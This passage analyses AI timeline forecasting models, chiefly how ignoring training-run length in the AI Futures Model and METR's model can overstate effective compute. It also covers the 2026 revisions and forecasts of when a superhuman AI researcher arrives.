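Leaving training runs out of a model has advantages. The eight parameters in METR's model are easy to inspect and vary. One reader complained that the AI Futures Model had an overwhelming number of parameters and that readers had to trust whoever had estimated them. Its developers replied that five of them matter most. The full model is also slow to solve, and even before the revision its graphs of very fast takeoffs looked jagged because the time steps were too coarse.

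Simulating training adds quantities that are hard to estimate: how long runs last, how much shorter they can become, and how much value old weights keep. Steady past growth fits any of the three rules, so forecasters cannot use historical data on effective compute to determine how much value old weights keep. That evidence has to come from experiments on continued pretraining and from information about what companies do, much of which they keep secret.

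But the product also contains a choice about the length of a run, namely zero. One can calculate when that choice becomes a serious error. Suppose a forecaster has fitted the product to a period in which software improved fivefold a year. Progress then speeds up, while spending keeps growing as before. If developers train from scratch in runs of L years, and the faster progress has lasted for at least one run, the product overstates the newest model's effective compute by a factor of

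exp(Δg × L)

where Δg is the increase in the growth rate of software.

| Software progress rises from fivefold a year to | Overstatement with 100-day runs | Overstatement with 225-day runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100-fold | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.3 | 26 |

An error of 20 percent is small compared with the uncertainty about the pace of software progress, but an error of 26-fold is not, although developers would probably shorten their training runs long before software improved 1,000-fold a year. The product is therefore a reasonable choice for forecasting automated coding if compute keeps growing roughly as it has. Even a rough simulation of training is better than assuming that runs take no time when forecasting the speed of takeoff or the effects of policies that suddenly change how much companies train.

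Fitting effective compute to past trends can also go wrong once AI contributes to research. The AI Futures Model used to assume that current progress was the same as human researchers would have made alone. The AI Futures Project corrected this in August because AI had begun to speed up the work noticeably. The old assumption made the model underestimate how much growth in effective compute had been behind recent capability gains. The model therefore also underestimated how much more growth automated coding would require, and predicted it too early.

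The revised model soon erred in the other direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had put the probability of at least that large a speed-up by November below 4 percent. The training delay probably explains little of this error, because it has little effect while progress is accelerating only mildly. Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the model's parameters and its structure but reached no firm conclusion about the cause.

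They also left the model unchanged and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the best human researchers without AI. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date was later. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027.

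The February date is only three months after the forecast. If frontier runs now last seven to eight months, as Epoch AI's trend implies, a model that reached this level in February would already have been in training in November. Under the restart rule, pretraining methods that Anthropic or its competitors discovered after that run started could only help the next model.
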